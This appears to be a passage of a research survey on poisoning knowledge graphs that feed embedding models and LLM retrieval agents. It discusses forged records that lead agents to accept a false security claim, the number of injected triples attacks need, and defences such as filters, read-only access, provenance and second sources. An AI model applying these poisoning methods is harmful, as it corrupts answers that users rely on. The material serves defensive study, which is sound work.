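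| What the false records looked like | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasonable names, but flaws such as a wrong file extension | 31.6 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Correct naming conventions and a reference to a security standard | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The above, plus records of reviews, tests and audits | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Names and context therefore affect whether models accept a claim. A wrong file extension alone made them reject the claim or hedge in most trials. But an insider can learn the right conventions by reading the rest of the graph, and none of the three models resisted a forgery that followed those conventions.

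The jump to 100 percent is probably a little smaller than it looks. The researchers say they counted only unqualified acceptance in this table. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim in 80 percent of the main trials with correct conventions, as reported earlier, not 100 percent. The experiment also does not show whether removing the flaws or adding the reference to a security standard mattered more, because both changes were made between the second and third levels.

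In the tests with plain text, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the claim in all 20 trials when the conventions were correct but there were no reviews or audits. They accepted it in all 20 when those records were added. The same attacker had fabricated the function, the reviews and the audits. A careful analyst would check whether the reviews and audits came from a separate system, since several records in one graph are not independent evidence if one person could have written them all.

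Records seem to matter less when they conflict with common knowledge, as they did for the insecure code. The records for the invented function did not conflict with it, so a model had little except names and records to judge by.

### Is the false fact false?

A fact that looks true and is missing from the graph may simply be true. Link prediction exists to find such facts, which makes it an awkward source of false ones. AURA's rule for predicted links is

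candidates = all (v, r, t′) where t′ is among the top N predictions and t′ ≠ t

Here v is the key entity and t is the recorded tail. A candidate counts as "false" only because its tail differs from t, so the rule treats the graph as if it were complete. As written, the rule would even allow a tail that another triple already records. If a film is recorded as both a drama and a thriller, a search that starts from "drama" could propose "thriller" as a false genre.

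In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, AURA used the fact that Lubbock, Texas, contains Texas Tech University to produce the "false" fact that Amarillo contains it. But Texas Tech opened a veterinary school in Amarillo in 2021, so the injected fact is arguably true.

How often an injected fact turns out to be true depends on the relation. A film has one original release year, so if the recorded year is right, any other year is wrong. But a film can have many genres, actors and filming locations, and graphs often list only some of them.

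Selecting facts by their effect on answers does not filter out true ones. Adding (Manchester by the Sea, filmed in, Beverly) to the toy graph would change the list of filming locations, so AURA would give the triple a high score even though it is true. The evaluation could then count the more complete answer as spoiled, because it compares the new answer with the old one rather than with the film's actual locations.

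Invented entities are safer in this respect, since most of their copied links will be false. But the language model can generate the name of something real, as it did with the sinking of the *Lusitania*. If it generates the title of a real film as the twin of an English-language drama, the copied language and genre may well be right for that film.

In another printed example, the question is about the genre of the film *Addicted*. The clean graph lists drama and thriller, and the falsified one adds comedy. But the retrieved facts include the director, the year and several actors of *Addicted to Love*, a real romantic comedy from 1997, so the extra genre may come from true facts about the wrong film.

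The facts injected into the code graph are much more certain to be false. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues invented the function and knew that the software did not contain it. Their fake package version was just as certainly false. The target answers in the attack on RoG and similar systems are less certain to be false, because GPT-4 suggested them and the paper describes no check that they were wrong. The medical attack paired common drugs with random diseases. Some of those drugs might help with those diseases, but random pairs are much less likely to be true than the top predictions of a model trained to find missing facts. In embedding attacks on extracts of Freebase, including those in *MaSS*, a target may also be true if it counts as false only because the extract lacks it.

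Researchers could fairly easily estimate how many generated "false" facts are actually true. They could hide a tenth of a graph's true facts, generate "false" facts from the rest, and count how many of the hidden facts appear among them. The count would be a minimum because it would miss true facts that nobody has recorded.

### Do more plausible facts do less damage?

In embedding models, more plausible false facts probably do less harm. Training on a triple that the model already scores as likely hardly changes its vectors, and the most harmful additions in *Mind The Margins* were mostly implausible.

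But an attacker also has to get the triple past whatever checks the graph has:

expected damage = chance of passing the checks × damage if it passes

Suppose a plausible triple passes a graph's checks 80 percent of the time, while an absurd one passes only 30 percent of the time but does twice as much damage. If the plausible triple does 1 unit of damage, its expected damage is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the absurd triple's is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so an attacker would do better with the plausible one. On a graph without checks, the absurd triple would do more damage. This may be why researchers who inject triples straight into a test graph so often end up with strange ones.

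A path like the one through Halifax avoids part of the conflict. The conclusion the attacker wants the model to reach can be quite implausible as long as each added triple is only slightly implausible, but this takes more edits.

For language models that look facts up, by contrast, plausibility usually makes a false fact more damaging. The model has to accept the fact before it can repeat it, and acceptance of the invented function rose from 0 to 100 percent as the forgery improved. AURA's results suggest the same. When Wang and colleagues chose false facts at random from their plausible candidates instead of by effect, the share of spoiled answers was only 10 to 15 percent lower.

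A false fact that is close to the truth may look plausible but fail to change the answer. Replacing Gloucester with Salem as a filming location would fool nearly everyone, but both are in Massachusetts, so the film's country would stay the same. To change the country, the attacker has to add something that more people could recognise as wrong. (Manchester, city of, England) is unusual because the shared name makes a large error look small. An attacker can't count on such a coincidence for every question.

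## How many edits does an attack need?

In published experiments, attackers have added between one and about 68,000 triples. The numbers are hard to compare because some attacks target one question, others target every question that contains a given pattern, and the largest are meant to damage the whole graph. The table shows a selection. Its symmetry rows come from *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, where the attacker supports a false fact by adding its reverse. The untargeted rows come from *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, where the attacker doesn't know what the model will have to predict.

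The "part consulted" is the part of the graph that most directly affects the answer. For embedding models, that is roughly the triples that mention the entity. The averages below are calculated from the sizes of the two graphs.

| Attack and system | Added | Whole graph | Part consulted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, DistMult on WN18RR | 1 per target | 86,835 triples | about 4 triples per entity | MRR 0.89, compared with 0.99 after a random addition |
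| Symmetry, DistMult on WN18RR | 2 per target | 86,835 triples | about 4 triples per entity | MRR 0.90 → 0.57 |
| Symmetry, DistMult on FB15k-237 | 2 per target | 272,115 triples | about 38 triples per entity | MRR 0.61 → 0.46 |
| Zhang and colleagues, TransE on WN18 | 6 per target | 40,943 entities | not reported | MRR 0.39 → 0.21 |
| Zhang and colleagues, TransE on FB15k | 8 per target | 14,951 entities | not reported | MRR 0.26 → 0.24 |
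| Xi and colleagues, GQE on medical treatments | 100 per pattern | 5.6 million triples | not reported | target answer in top five: 10% → 86% |
| Xi and colleagues, KG2E on WordNet | 100 per pattern | 93,000 triples | not reported | target answer in top five: 0% → 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues, RoG on WebQSP | 20 per question | 637 million triples | extract of 4,228 triples | F1 70.3% → 38.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues, SubgraphRAG on WebQSP | 20 per question | 637 million triples | same extract, then 100 triples | F1 66.9% → 50.2% |
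| *Oracle Poisoning*, nine models with a tool | 3 nodes per claim | 42 million nodes | 3 nodes | claim accepted in all 269 valid trials |
| Untargeted, DistMult on WN18RR | about 8,700 in all | 86,835 triples | whole graph | Hits@10 52.9% → 47.7% |
| Untargeted, DistMult on FB15k-237 | about 27,200 in all | 272,115 triples | whole graph | Hits@10 40.4% → 38.3% |

The units also differ, because the budget in *Oracle Poisoning* counts nodes rather than triples. A node in a code graph can have a name, a file and security notes as well as its links, so three nodes amount to well over three triples. The altered record counts as one modified node, but in triples the change is one deletion and three additions, because one property changed from false to true and two empty properties received values.

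### A share of what?

Three nodes are 0.000007 percent of a graph of 42 million nodes, and Zhao and colleagues' 20 triples would be about 0.000003 percent of Freebase. These percentages have little to do with whether the attack works.

The same 20 triples make up about 0.5 percent of an average extract but could fill a fifth of SubgraphRAG's prompt. In the Bachelet example, six of the seven paths that RoG retrieved were false. In the main agent test, the tool returned three functions, all planted, so the model saw only false records about the software.

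ROAR shows the same problem with a fixed budget. Its 100 false facts were 0.11 percent of the WordNet graph but only 0.002 percent of the medical graph, yet the attack did better on medical treatments than on WordNet. The two tests used different embedding models, so the comparison is loose. But the tests on treatments and diagnoses used the same graph, model and budget, and the target answer reached the top five more than twice as often for treatments as for diagnoses.

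For embedding models, the number of facts about an entity is a better guide to how many edits an attack needs than the share of the graph added. The symmetry attack on DistMult added similar shares to both graphs, at most 3.0 percent to WN18RR and 2.5 percent to FB15k-237, but it lowered the targets' MRR by 36 percent on WN18RR and 25 percent on FB15k-237. An average entity already appears in about four triples in WN18RR and about 38 in FB15k-237, so an added triple is a larger share of the facts about it in WN18RR.

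The false facts' share of the whole graph affects how likely a curator is to find them by chance. A curator who checked 10,000 random triples in Freebase would have about a one in 3,200 chance of coming across any of the 20 false ones. The share is also a sensible measure for untargeted attacks, which are meant to affect the whole graph.

### What do extra edits add?

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of edits per target for TransE on WN18. Each further addition or deletion did some damage, but less than the one before. They attribute this to the program making the most valuable edits first and eventually running out of them.

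Graph retrieval shows a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of triples injected per wrong answer for RoG and GCR. Up to four, adding triples made the answers worse and ranked the attacker's answers higher. Beyond four, accuracy and the attack measures stayed largely stable. They note that RoG was already giving few exactly correct answers by then, so that score could not fall much further.

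That explains RoG's exact match, which was down to 8.9 percent, but not its F1 of 38.1 percent or the result for GCR, which still answered 34.5 percent of the WebQSP questions exactly. It seems more likely that a fifth path to the same wrong answer gives the language model little information that the first four did not. The budget also depends on the number of wrong answers, which was always five. An attacker who cared about only one of them might need only four triples, about 0.1 percent of the extract, but the experiment doesn't test this.

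With ROAR, adding more false facts can weaken the attack. Xi and colleagues varied the number of false facts in the graph and the number of pieces of misleading evidence in the query. The combined attack came close to its best results with 50 to 100 facts and one or two pieces of evidence, and each made the other more effective. Without any false facts, the first piece of evidence raised the target answer's Hits@5 by 0.44. The paper gives a figure of 0.58 with 50 false facts, but it is unclear whether this is the increase or the final score. With 200 false facts, the attack that promotes a chosen answer became less effective.

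The one-dimensional malware example can show how false facts get in each other's way. Projecting from BusyBox gives 4, the average of Mirai at 2 and BrickerBot at 6, and the attacker wants to move this to 1. Suppose ten other malware programs are at 1, and the attacker adds false triples linking all of them to BusyBox:

average = (2 + 6 + 10 × 1)/12 = 1.5
BusyBox and PDoS: (1.5 + 6)/2 + 10 = 13.75, closest to the credential reset

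The next-best candidates are ten programs at 3. Any one of them would have helped at the start, when the average was 4. After the first ten, they pull it back up:

average = (2 + 6 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 3)/22 = 2.18
BusyBox and PDoS: (2.18 + 6)/2 + 10 = 14.09, closest to BrickerBot's remedy

ROAR misses this effect because it scores each fact separately. Xi and colleagues add that real triples only approximate the calculated shift, which introduces more noise.

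The curve for language models in *Oracle Poisoning* measures something slightly different. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the false security claim as plain text, with 30 trials at each budget:

| Nodes | Invented evidence | Claim accepted | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The function that cleans users' input | 0% | 0–11.6% |
| 3 | The function, a code review and a penetration test | 53.3% | 34.3–71.7% |
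| 5 | All of these, a security audit and an automated code scan | 80.0% | 61.4–92.3% |

The rise from one node to three is clear, but the rise from three to five is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Each step adds new kinds of supporting evidence, so the curve doesn't show what would happen if the attacker added only more functions.

Gemini accepted the claim every time when a tool returned three nodes, though not the same three as in the text version. The tool returned the function that receives the user's request, the invented cleaning function and the function that queries the database, but no review or penetration test. Its content is closest to the one-node version, which Gemini always rejected as text. Delivering the claim through a tool seems to have helped the attacker more than adding four records did. The researchers did not try a smaller version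 of this forgery through the tool, but their altered record, a single node, also succeeded there.

### What raises the number?

A question with more conditions is harder to attack. In the malware example, the BusyBox projection has to move by more than 2 for each other condition that points to BrickerBot. With one such condition, five false triples with malware at position 1 are enough. With two, the projection has to move by more than 4, but any number of these triples can move it by at most 3, so the attacker would need different false facts. In a formal query, each extra condition may need its own false triple.

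An attack also needs more edits when the graph holds more true facts about an entity, because they dilute the false ones. According to the symmetry attack paper, FB15k-237 would probably need more triples per target than its experiments used. Zhang and colleagues try to move entities rather than relations for the same reason. They report that Freebase has over 30 million entities but only 1,345 types of relation, so a typical relation's vector is learned from far more facts than a typical entity's.

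The deletion experiments suggest that redundant paths make a right answer harder to remove. Adding a wrong answer is no harder when those paths exist. With a language model, the true paths may still matter because they compete with the false ones in the prompt. RoG had retrieved only one true path in the Bachelet example, and Zhao and colleagues did not test how the result changes with more.

The number of edits needed to create a false path depends on what the graph already contains. If the first hop of a two-hop path exists, the attacker needs to add only the second. If not, Zhao and colleagues' program adds both hops through a random entity. Four added triples therefore create four false paths in the first case and two in the second. Zhang and colleagues' indirect attack needs even more edits, up to 60 additions per target, because only a small part of each edit's influence reaches the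 target.

Attacking more questions takes more false triples, unless the questions share a relation that one false fact can corrupt. At 20 triples each, the 1,628 WebQSP questions needed up to 32,560. Zhao and colleagues put each question's false triples into a separate extract, so they could not affect other questions. In a shared graph, the system might retrieve false triples planted for one question about Chile when answering another, which could strengthen the attack or make it easier to notice.

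In embedding experiments, researchers add the triples for all targets and then retrain the model once, so an effect listed as "two per target" may include some damage from edits meant for other targets. Adding random triples anywhere in the graph gives a rough estimate of that damage. With as many random triples as in the symmetry attack, DistMult's MRR on WN18RR fell only from 0.90 to 0.88. ComplEx's MRR on FB15k-237 fell from 0.61 to 0.55, which is more than half of the drop to 0.51 that the symmetry attack caused.

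### One question or the whole graph?

The untargeted attacks changed 5 to 25 percent of the graph, or about 13,600 to 68,000 triples on FB15k-237. At 10 percent, the attacker added 1.3 triples per test fact on FB15k-237 and 2.8 on WN18RR. Comparing these figures with the two per target in the symmetry attack is misleading, because the untargeted attacker doesn't know the test facts and the damage also extends to predictions nobody tested.

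Knowing the targets doesn't always make an attack stronger. *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* compares attacks that add equal numbers of facts, measuring their effect on facts that TransE had predicted well. On FB15k-237, the rule-based attack lowered the MRR of those facts from 0.52 to 0.47, while the composition attack, which was designed for chosen targets, lowered it only to 0.49. However, composition is a weak attack on TransE, so a stronger targeted attack might have outperformed the rule-based one.

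The number of triples each attack needs also depends differently on the size of the graph. If a retriever starts from the topic entity, a false path for one question should need about the same number of triples however many unrelated facts the graph contains. General damage needs more triples as the graph grows. If damaging Freebase also required false triples equal to 10 percent of the graph, the attacker would have to add about 64 million. Wikidata's editors and bots together make at most about 1,100 edits a minute. At that rate, with one triple per edit, adding them would take 40 days.

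## What limits the effect of injected facts?

Even an attacker who can rewrite a whole knowledge graph will achieve little if the question-answering system barely uses the graph. Some limits on poisoning are accidental, like this one, while others come from countermeasures researchers have tried against their own attacks.

### Models that barely use the graph

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested how well two models could still answer multiple-choice questions after nearly every triple in ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, had been changed or deleted. The models, RN and MHGRN, combine the language model BERT with a second network that turns the triples around a question and an answer option into a vector. The researchers trained both models on the original graph and froze them before altering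 it. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT alone) | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped at random | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Least plausible relations | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Tails replaced | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
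| All but ten triples deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Implausible relations chosen to preserve accuracy | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |

On OpenBookQA, the models did about as well with ten triples as with the whole graph, so the facts in the graph can explain little of their advantage over BERT alone. More than half of that advantage remained when the researchers replaced the graph's vector with zeros. Training with a second network may have helped regardless of what the graph contained. The rest probably came from the vectors of individual entities and relations, because accuracy fell to between 64 and 65 percent when the researchers randomized those vectors.

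False facts can do little damage to such a model, but only because it gains little from true ones. The graph mattered more on CommonsenseQA, whose questions come from ConceptNet. It added 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points there, and the simple alterations removed the whole gain. Still, the worst result was only 2.4 points below BERT alone.

None of these alterations was meant to promote a particular wrong option, and one was designed to keep accuracy high, so a deliberate attack might still succeed. But the experiment shows that a graph can change a great deal without affecting the answers. This suggests that researchers who report that a system withstands false triples should also report how well it does without a graph.

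### What the language model already knows

Newer systems put triples into the prompt of a language model, which may have learned a different answer in training. In the master's thesis *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro (2026) measured how often the model then follows the graph. For 1,462 WebQSP questions, Dell'Oro replaced the right answers throughout each question's graph, so that no true answer remained alongside the false one. The replacements ranged from slight variations through comical ones to meaningless eight-character strings.

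RoG or GCR retrieved the paths, and GPT-4.1-nano wrote the answers. The table covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without a graph and for which the system found a path to the altered answer. The numbers are percentages of answers, and the rest matched neither the altered answer nor the true one.

| Replacement | GCR: altered answer | GCR: true answer | RoG: altered answer | RoG: true answer |
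|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 72 | 11 | 57 | 26 |
| Significant | 59 | 13 | 46 | 24 |
| Comical | 69 | 12 | 50 | 31 |
| Meaningless string | 28 | 28 | 8 | 50 |

When the false answer was readable, the model replaced a correct answer with it in about half to three quarters of cases. The full GPT-4.1 did so in 49 to 76 percent of cases on a subset of 86 questions.

Knowing the right answer gave surprisingly little protection. With GCR and slight changes, GPT-4.1-nano adopted 72 percent of the altered answers when it had been right on its own, and 67 percent when it had been wrong. The questions it got right were also easier for the whole system, which followed the intact graph on 95 percent of them compared with 84 percent of the others. Divided by those baselines, the adoption rates are 76 percent when the model had been right and 80 percent when it had been wrong, so knowledge helped a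 little. For RoG, the adjusted rates are 61 and 71 percent. Dell'Oro checked 100 answers that had counted as wrong and found 44 of them acceptable, so the "wrong" group included many questions the model could answer. The true effect of knowledge may therefore be larger.

In the thesis, GCR followed the altered graph more often than RoG did, although it had resisted the attack by Zhao and colleagues better. Zhao and colleagues left the true triples in place, so GCR's small model could still select a true path, but the thesis's graph had no true path to select. If this explains the difference, GCR would lose its advantage wherever the graph lacks the true fact.

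Telling a model to rely more or less on the graph only replaces one kind of error with another. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* reports that some models ignore a changed fact, others follow it too far, and both failures persisted across different prompts and after further training. The tests used a single changed link and two-hop questions, about the size of the Manchester example.

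### Graphs with missing facts

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, tested what happens when the triple that directly answers a question is missing but the answer still follows from other triples. For example, a system without the triple for Justin Bieber's brother could find him as another child of Bieber's father. They mined rules for such inferences from three graphs, deleted triples that the rules could recover, and wrote questions about them. The questions could therefore still be answered from the remaining triples. *MissDiag* (2026) points out that a lower score on an incomplete graph can reflect missing evidence, the system's response to it or the method of scoring, and in many earlier tests the remaining triples may not have been enough to answer the question.

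All six systems, including RoG, G-Retriever and GNN-RAG, recovered the answers much less often without the direct triple, even on a small graph of family relations with simple rules. The drop was smaller for systems trained on graphs than for those that only prompt a language model.

This weakness probably makes indirect attacks harder. An attacker who adds only supporting facts, as in the composition attack on embedding models, relies on the system to draw the false conclusion, which these systems often fail to do. But the weakness helps an attacker who adds the false conclusion directly, because a system that can't infer the missing true fact can't compare the false one with it. Zhou and colleagues injected no false facts, so neither effect has been measured.

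A system may also retrieve a false triple without using it in its answer, as can happen with true ones. When asked for the actor Ian Holm's spouse, one system retrieved the triple naming Penelope Wilton but answered "Marriage", apparently because many other retrieved paths ended in types of union.

Some answers may not depend on the graph. The systems scored much higher with readable entity names than with random numbers, and Freebase's official identifiers were hardly better than random ones. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on memorised answers. That is plausible, but a model can also infer from a name that an entity is a person and not a type of union, so memory may explain only part of the difference.

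Systems that fill gaps in the graph may lose some of this accidental protection. El Khatib and Difallah's system recovers missing paths from learned graph structure instead of the language model's memory. This avoids invented facts, but an attacker who can influence the learned vectors might also influence the recovered paths.

When software builds a graph from text, planted passages often end up in small groups of entities with few links to the rest of the graph. *KEPo* gives this as a reason ordinary text poisoning ranks low in GraphRAG. But this isolation only protects against attackers who don't know about it, and KEPo's attack gets around it by linking the false fact to a true one.

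### Removing the facts that fit worst

A curator could try to delete false facts before the system uses them. Xi and colleagues tested this against ROAR, their attack on multi-step queries. They scored every fact with the same fitness measure that ROAR uses to choose false ones, and removed those with the lowest scores. The filter can work despite the shared measure, probably because ROAR chooses facts that fit its target positions for the vectors, and the vectors move only part of the way there.

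When the attacker used only false facts, removing 30 percent of the facts instead of 10 percent lowered the target answer's Hits@5 by 0.23 for vulnerability queries. The table shows how the filter affected Hits@5 on ordinary queries.

| Facts removed | Vulnerabilities | Diagnoses | Freebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

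Raising the share of facts removed from 10 to 30 percent therefore reduced performance on ordinary vulnerability queries by 0.21, almost as much as it reduced the attack's. This is because the attacker added only 100 of the threat graph's 996,000 facts. Removing 30 percent deletes about 299,000 facts, so even a filter that catches every false fact also deletes about 3,000 true ones for each false one. The filter on the medical graph built from abstracts involved a similar trade-off, and most of AURA's false facts survived cleaning.

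A language model can also act as the filter. In *Less is More* (2025), a model gives each extracted triple a reliability score, and the system keeps only those above a threshold:

kept triples = all (h, r, t) with score(h, r, t) ≥ δ

A judge meant to remove extraction errors would probably reject (Massachusetts, part of, United Kingdom), but it might well accept (Manchester, city of, England), which is true of the better-known Manchester.

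Xi and colleagues tried a second countermeasure against the misleading evidence that ROAR can add to queries. They generated misleading versions of the training queries, paired them with the right answers and trained the system on both. This weakened attempts to promote a chosen answer, especially when the training queries contained more misleading evidence than the attack did. It helped much less when the attacker would accept any wrong answer, because many different answers would then serve the attacker's purpose. It can't help against false facts alone, because the user's query is then ordinary and the error is in the graph.

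### Closing the write path and adding a second source

Giving the agents' shared database connection a read-only role completely blocks the direct route for the *Oracle Poisoning* attacks, whatever model the agent uses and however convincing the forgery. This usually takes one configuration change. But false facts can still enter through the software that fills the graph, an administrator's account or a compromised supplier, and agents that legitimately need to write require a different setup. Read-only access also doesn't suit a public graph like Wikidata, which depends on letting strangers edit.

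Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also gave agents a second tool, which searched the source code and found no trace of the invented security function. With the graph alone, all three models accepted the function. With both tools, GPT-5-mini clearly accepted it in two of eight valid trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none of their ten trials each. Most answers pointed out the contradiction or rejected the claim.

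These results are encouraging, but they come from very few trials. The highest reported rate, 25 percent, rests on two answers. The lowest, 0 percent, is Claude's, but the raters classed four of its ten answers as mixed. If those four accepted the claim with caveats, as Claude's mixed answers did in the main test, Claude's rate would be 40 percent.

The kind of second source also matters. In an earlier test, an agent searched records of development work and found no trace of the function, but this proved little because those records don't cover every change. A code repository is supposed to contain all of the code, so a function missing from it almost certainly doesn't exist. The closed-world assumption, that anything not recorded is false, holds in this setting. For the film question, a triple's absence from a second graph would prove little, so the agent would need a source that explicitly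 places Manchester in Massachusetts.

CS-RAG uses text as its second source. According to *Don't Worry About Quality*, the system can return to the text, so it doesn't have to continue along a bad path in the graph. This would help less if the attacker had planted the false fact in the text itself. Wen and colleagues report that their small edits to source documents evaded existing defences.

### Naming the suspect

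In the *Oracle Poisoning* tests, instructions alone did not stop models from accepting false records, even as the system prompts became more forceful. One prompt told the model to verify all tool responses independently. The models acknowledged the instruction in their reasoning but accepted the records anyway. They had only one tool, so they had no independent way to verify anything.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues then challenged the models after their first answers. In one version, they named the invented function, suggested that an attacker might have injected it and asked for a new assessment. In the other, they asked only whether any of the data might be unreliable. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the models then rejected or questioned the records, with about 30 trials in each case.

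| Model | Named, false records from a tool | Named, false records as plain text | General, false records | General, genuine records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 43.3 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 26.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

The general challenge made the models more suspicious of everything. This is what one would expect, because a well-made false record looks the same as a genuine one, and the challenge adds no information about which is which. Suppose one record in 1,000 is false. GPT-5-mini would flag about 967 of them, and a flagged record would be no more likely to be false than one picked at random:

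chance that a flagged record is false = (0.967 × 1) / (0.967 × 1,000) = 1/1,000

The named challenge added information about which record to doubt and how it might have got there, but the defender had to know this already. Someone who suspects a particular function could look for it in the code, which would be more reliable than asking the model again.

It is also unclear how much the named challenge helped the models tell true from false. The reported catch rates cover only false records, so a model that agrees whenever a user suggests tampering would score 100 percent, but it would also reject genuine functions. A fair test would name a genuine function half the time. The researchers mention another possible distortion, which is that their tool returned the same reply to every query. A model asked to reconsider might have treated that as suspicious.

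### Records of where a fact came from

Provenance is a record of who added a fact, when, and from what source. The simplest form is an older copy of the graph. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues showed agents a copy without the invented function, the agents recognised the function as new and flagged it as suspicious. The tests with altered records showed that an older copy does not help when the attacker changes an existing record. It would probably work less well on a graph that grows quickly, where most new facts are true.

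The researchers propose a stronger form, in which every record carries a cryptographic signature that ties its current state to a particular import, code change or administrator's action. An attacker who edited the record directly could not produce a valid signature, so the agent would detect the tampering. They also suggest checking whether a change in the graph matches a change elsewhere. For example, if a function's record changes to describe it as safe, the code should have changed too. They have not tested either idea.

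AURA's encrypted tags offer some indirect evidence that marking facts can work, since they let the owner's system ignore the false ones. But the owner knows which facts are false, while an ordinary curator does not. A signature shows only where a fact came from, so a false abstract that passes through the normal import would get a valid signature, as would a registered user's false edit to Wikidata.

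Requiring a source for every fact would also exclude some true ones. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a provenance gap in systems that add missing links to a graph. These systems can add a correct link that no available source confirms.

### Choosing among several paths

A system can also collect a candidate answer from each path and choose between them in a separate step. *Stepwise Reasoning Enhancement for LLMs via External Subgraph Generation* (2026) scores each path by combining the language model's confidence, ρ, with a measure of how consistent the path is with the graph, η:

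reliability of a path = λρ + (1 − λ)η

It then adds up the support for each answer across all paths. This should suppress an error that appears on only one path, as random errors often do.

A deliberate attacker can add more false paths. In the Michelle Bachelet example, RoG retrieved one true path to Spanish and two false paths to German. If all the paths had equal scores, adding up the support for each answer would select German. RoG at least included Spanish in its list. The consistency score might not help, because the false paths do exist in the graph. RoG uses a language model to weigh the paths partly because a simple majority vote is sensitive to noise.

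Counting independent sources instead of paths would be safer, because two paths from the same anonymous account would then count once. This requires provenance records, and nobody appears to have tested this approach against injected triples.

### Attackers who know the defence

None of the tests described here used an attacker who knew the defence and redesigned the attack to get around it. Xi and colleagues note that defences for other kinds of machine learning often fail against such attackers. They came closest to testing this when they varied the amount of misleading evidence. The trained defence worked best against attacks that used less of it than the training had, so an attacker who knew this could use more.

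An attacker might also get past the fitness filter without much difficulty by discarding any false fact that scores badly on a substitute model, although the remaining facts might move the vectors less. Scorpius, the attack on the medical graph, already selects for plausibility, but a strict filter still weakened it.

For the agent with two tools, *Oracle Poisoning* discusses an attacker who also plants a dummy function in the source code so that the code search confirms the false record. The attacker would need write access to the code and would have to get the change past reviewers and automated checks, which is much harder than editing the graph. How much harder depends on whether the two sources are independent, because one compromised account might be able to write to both.
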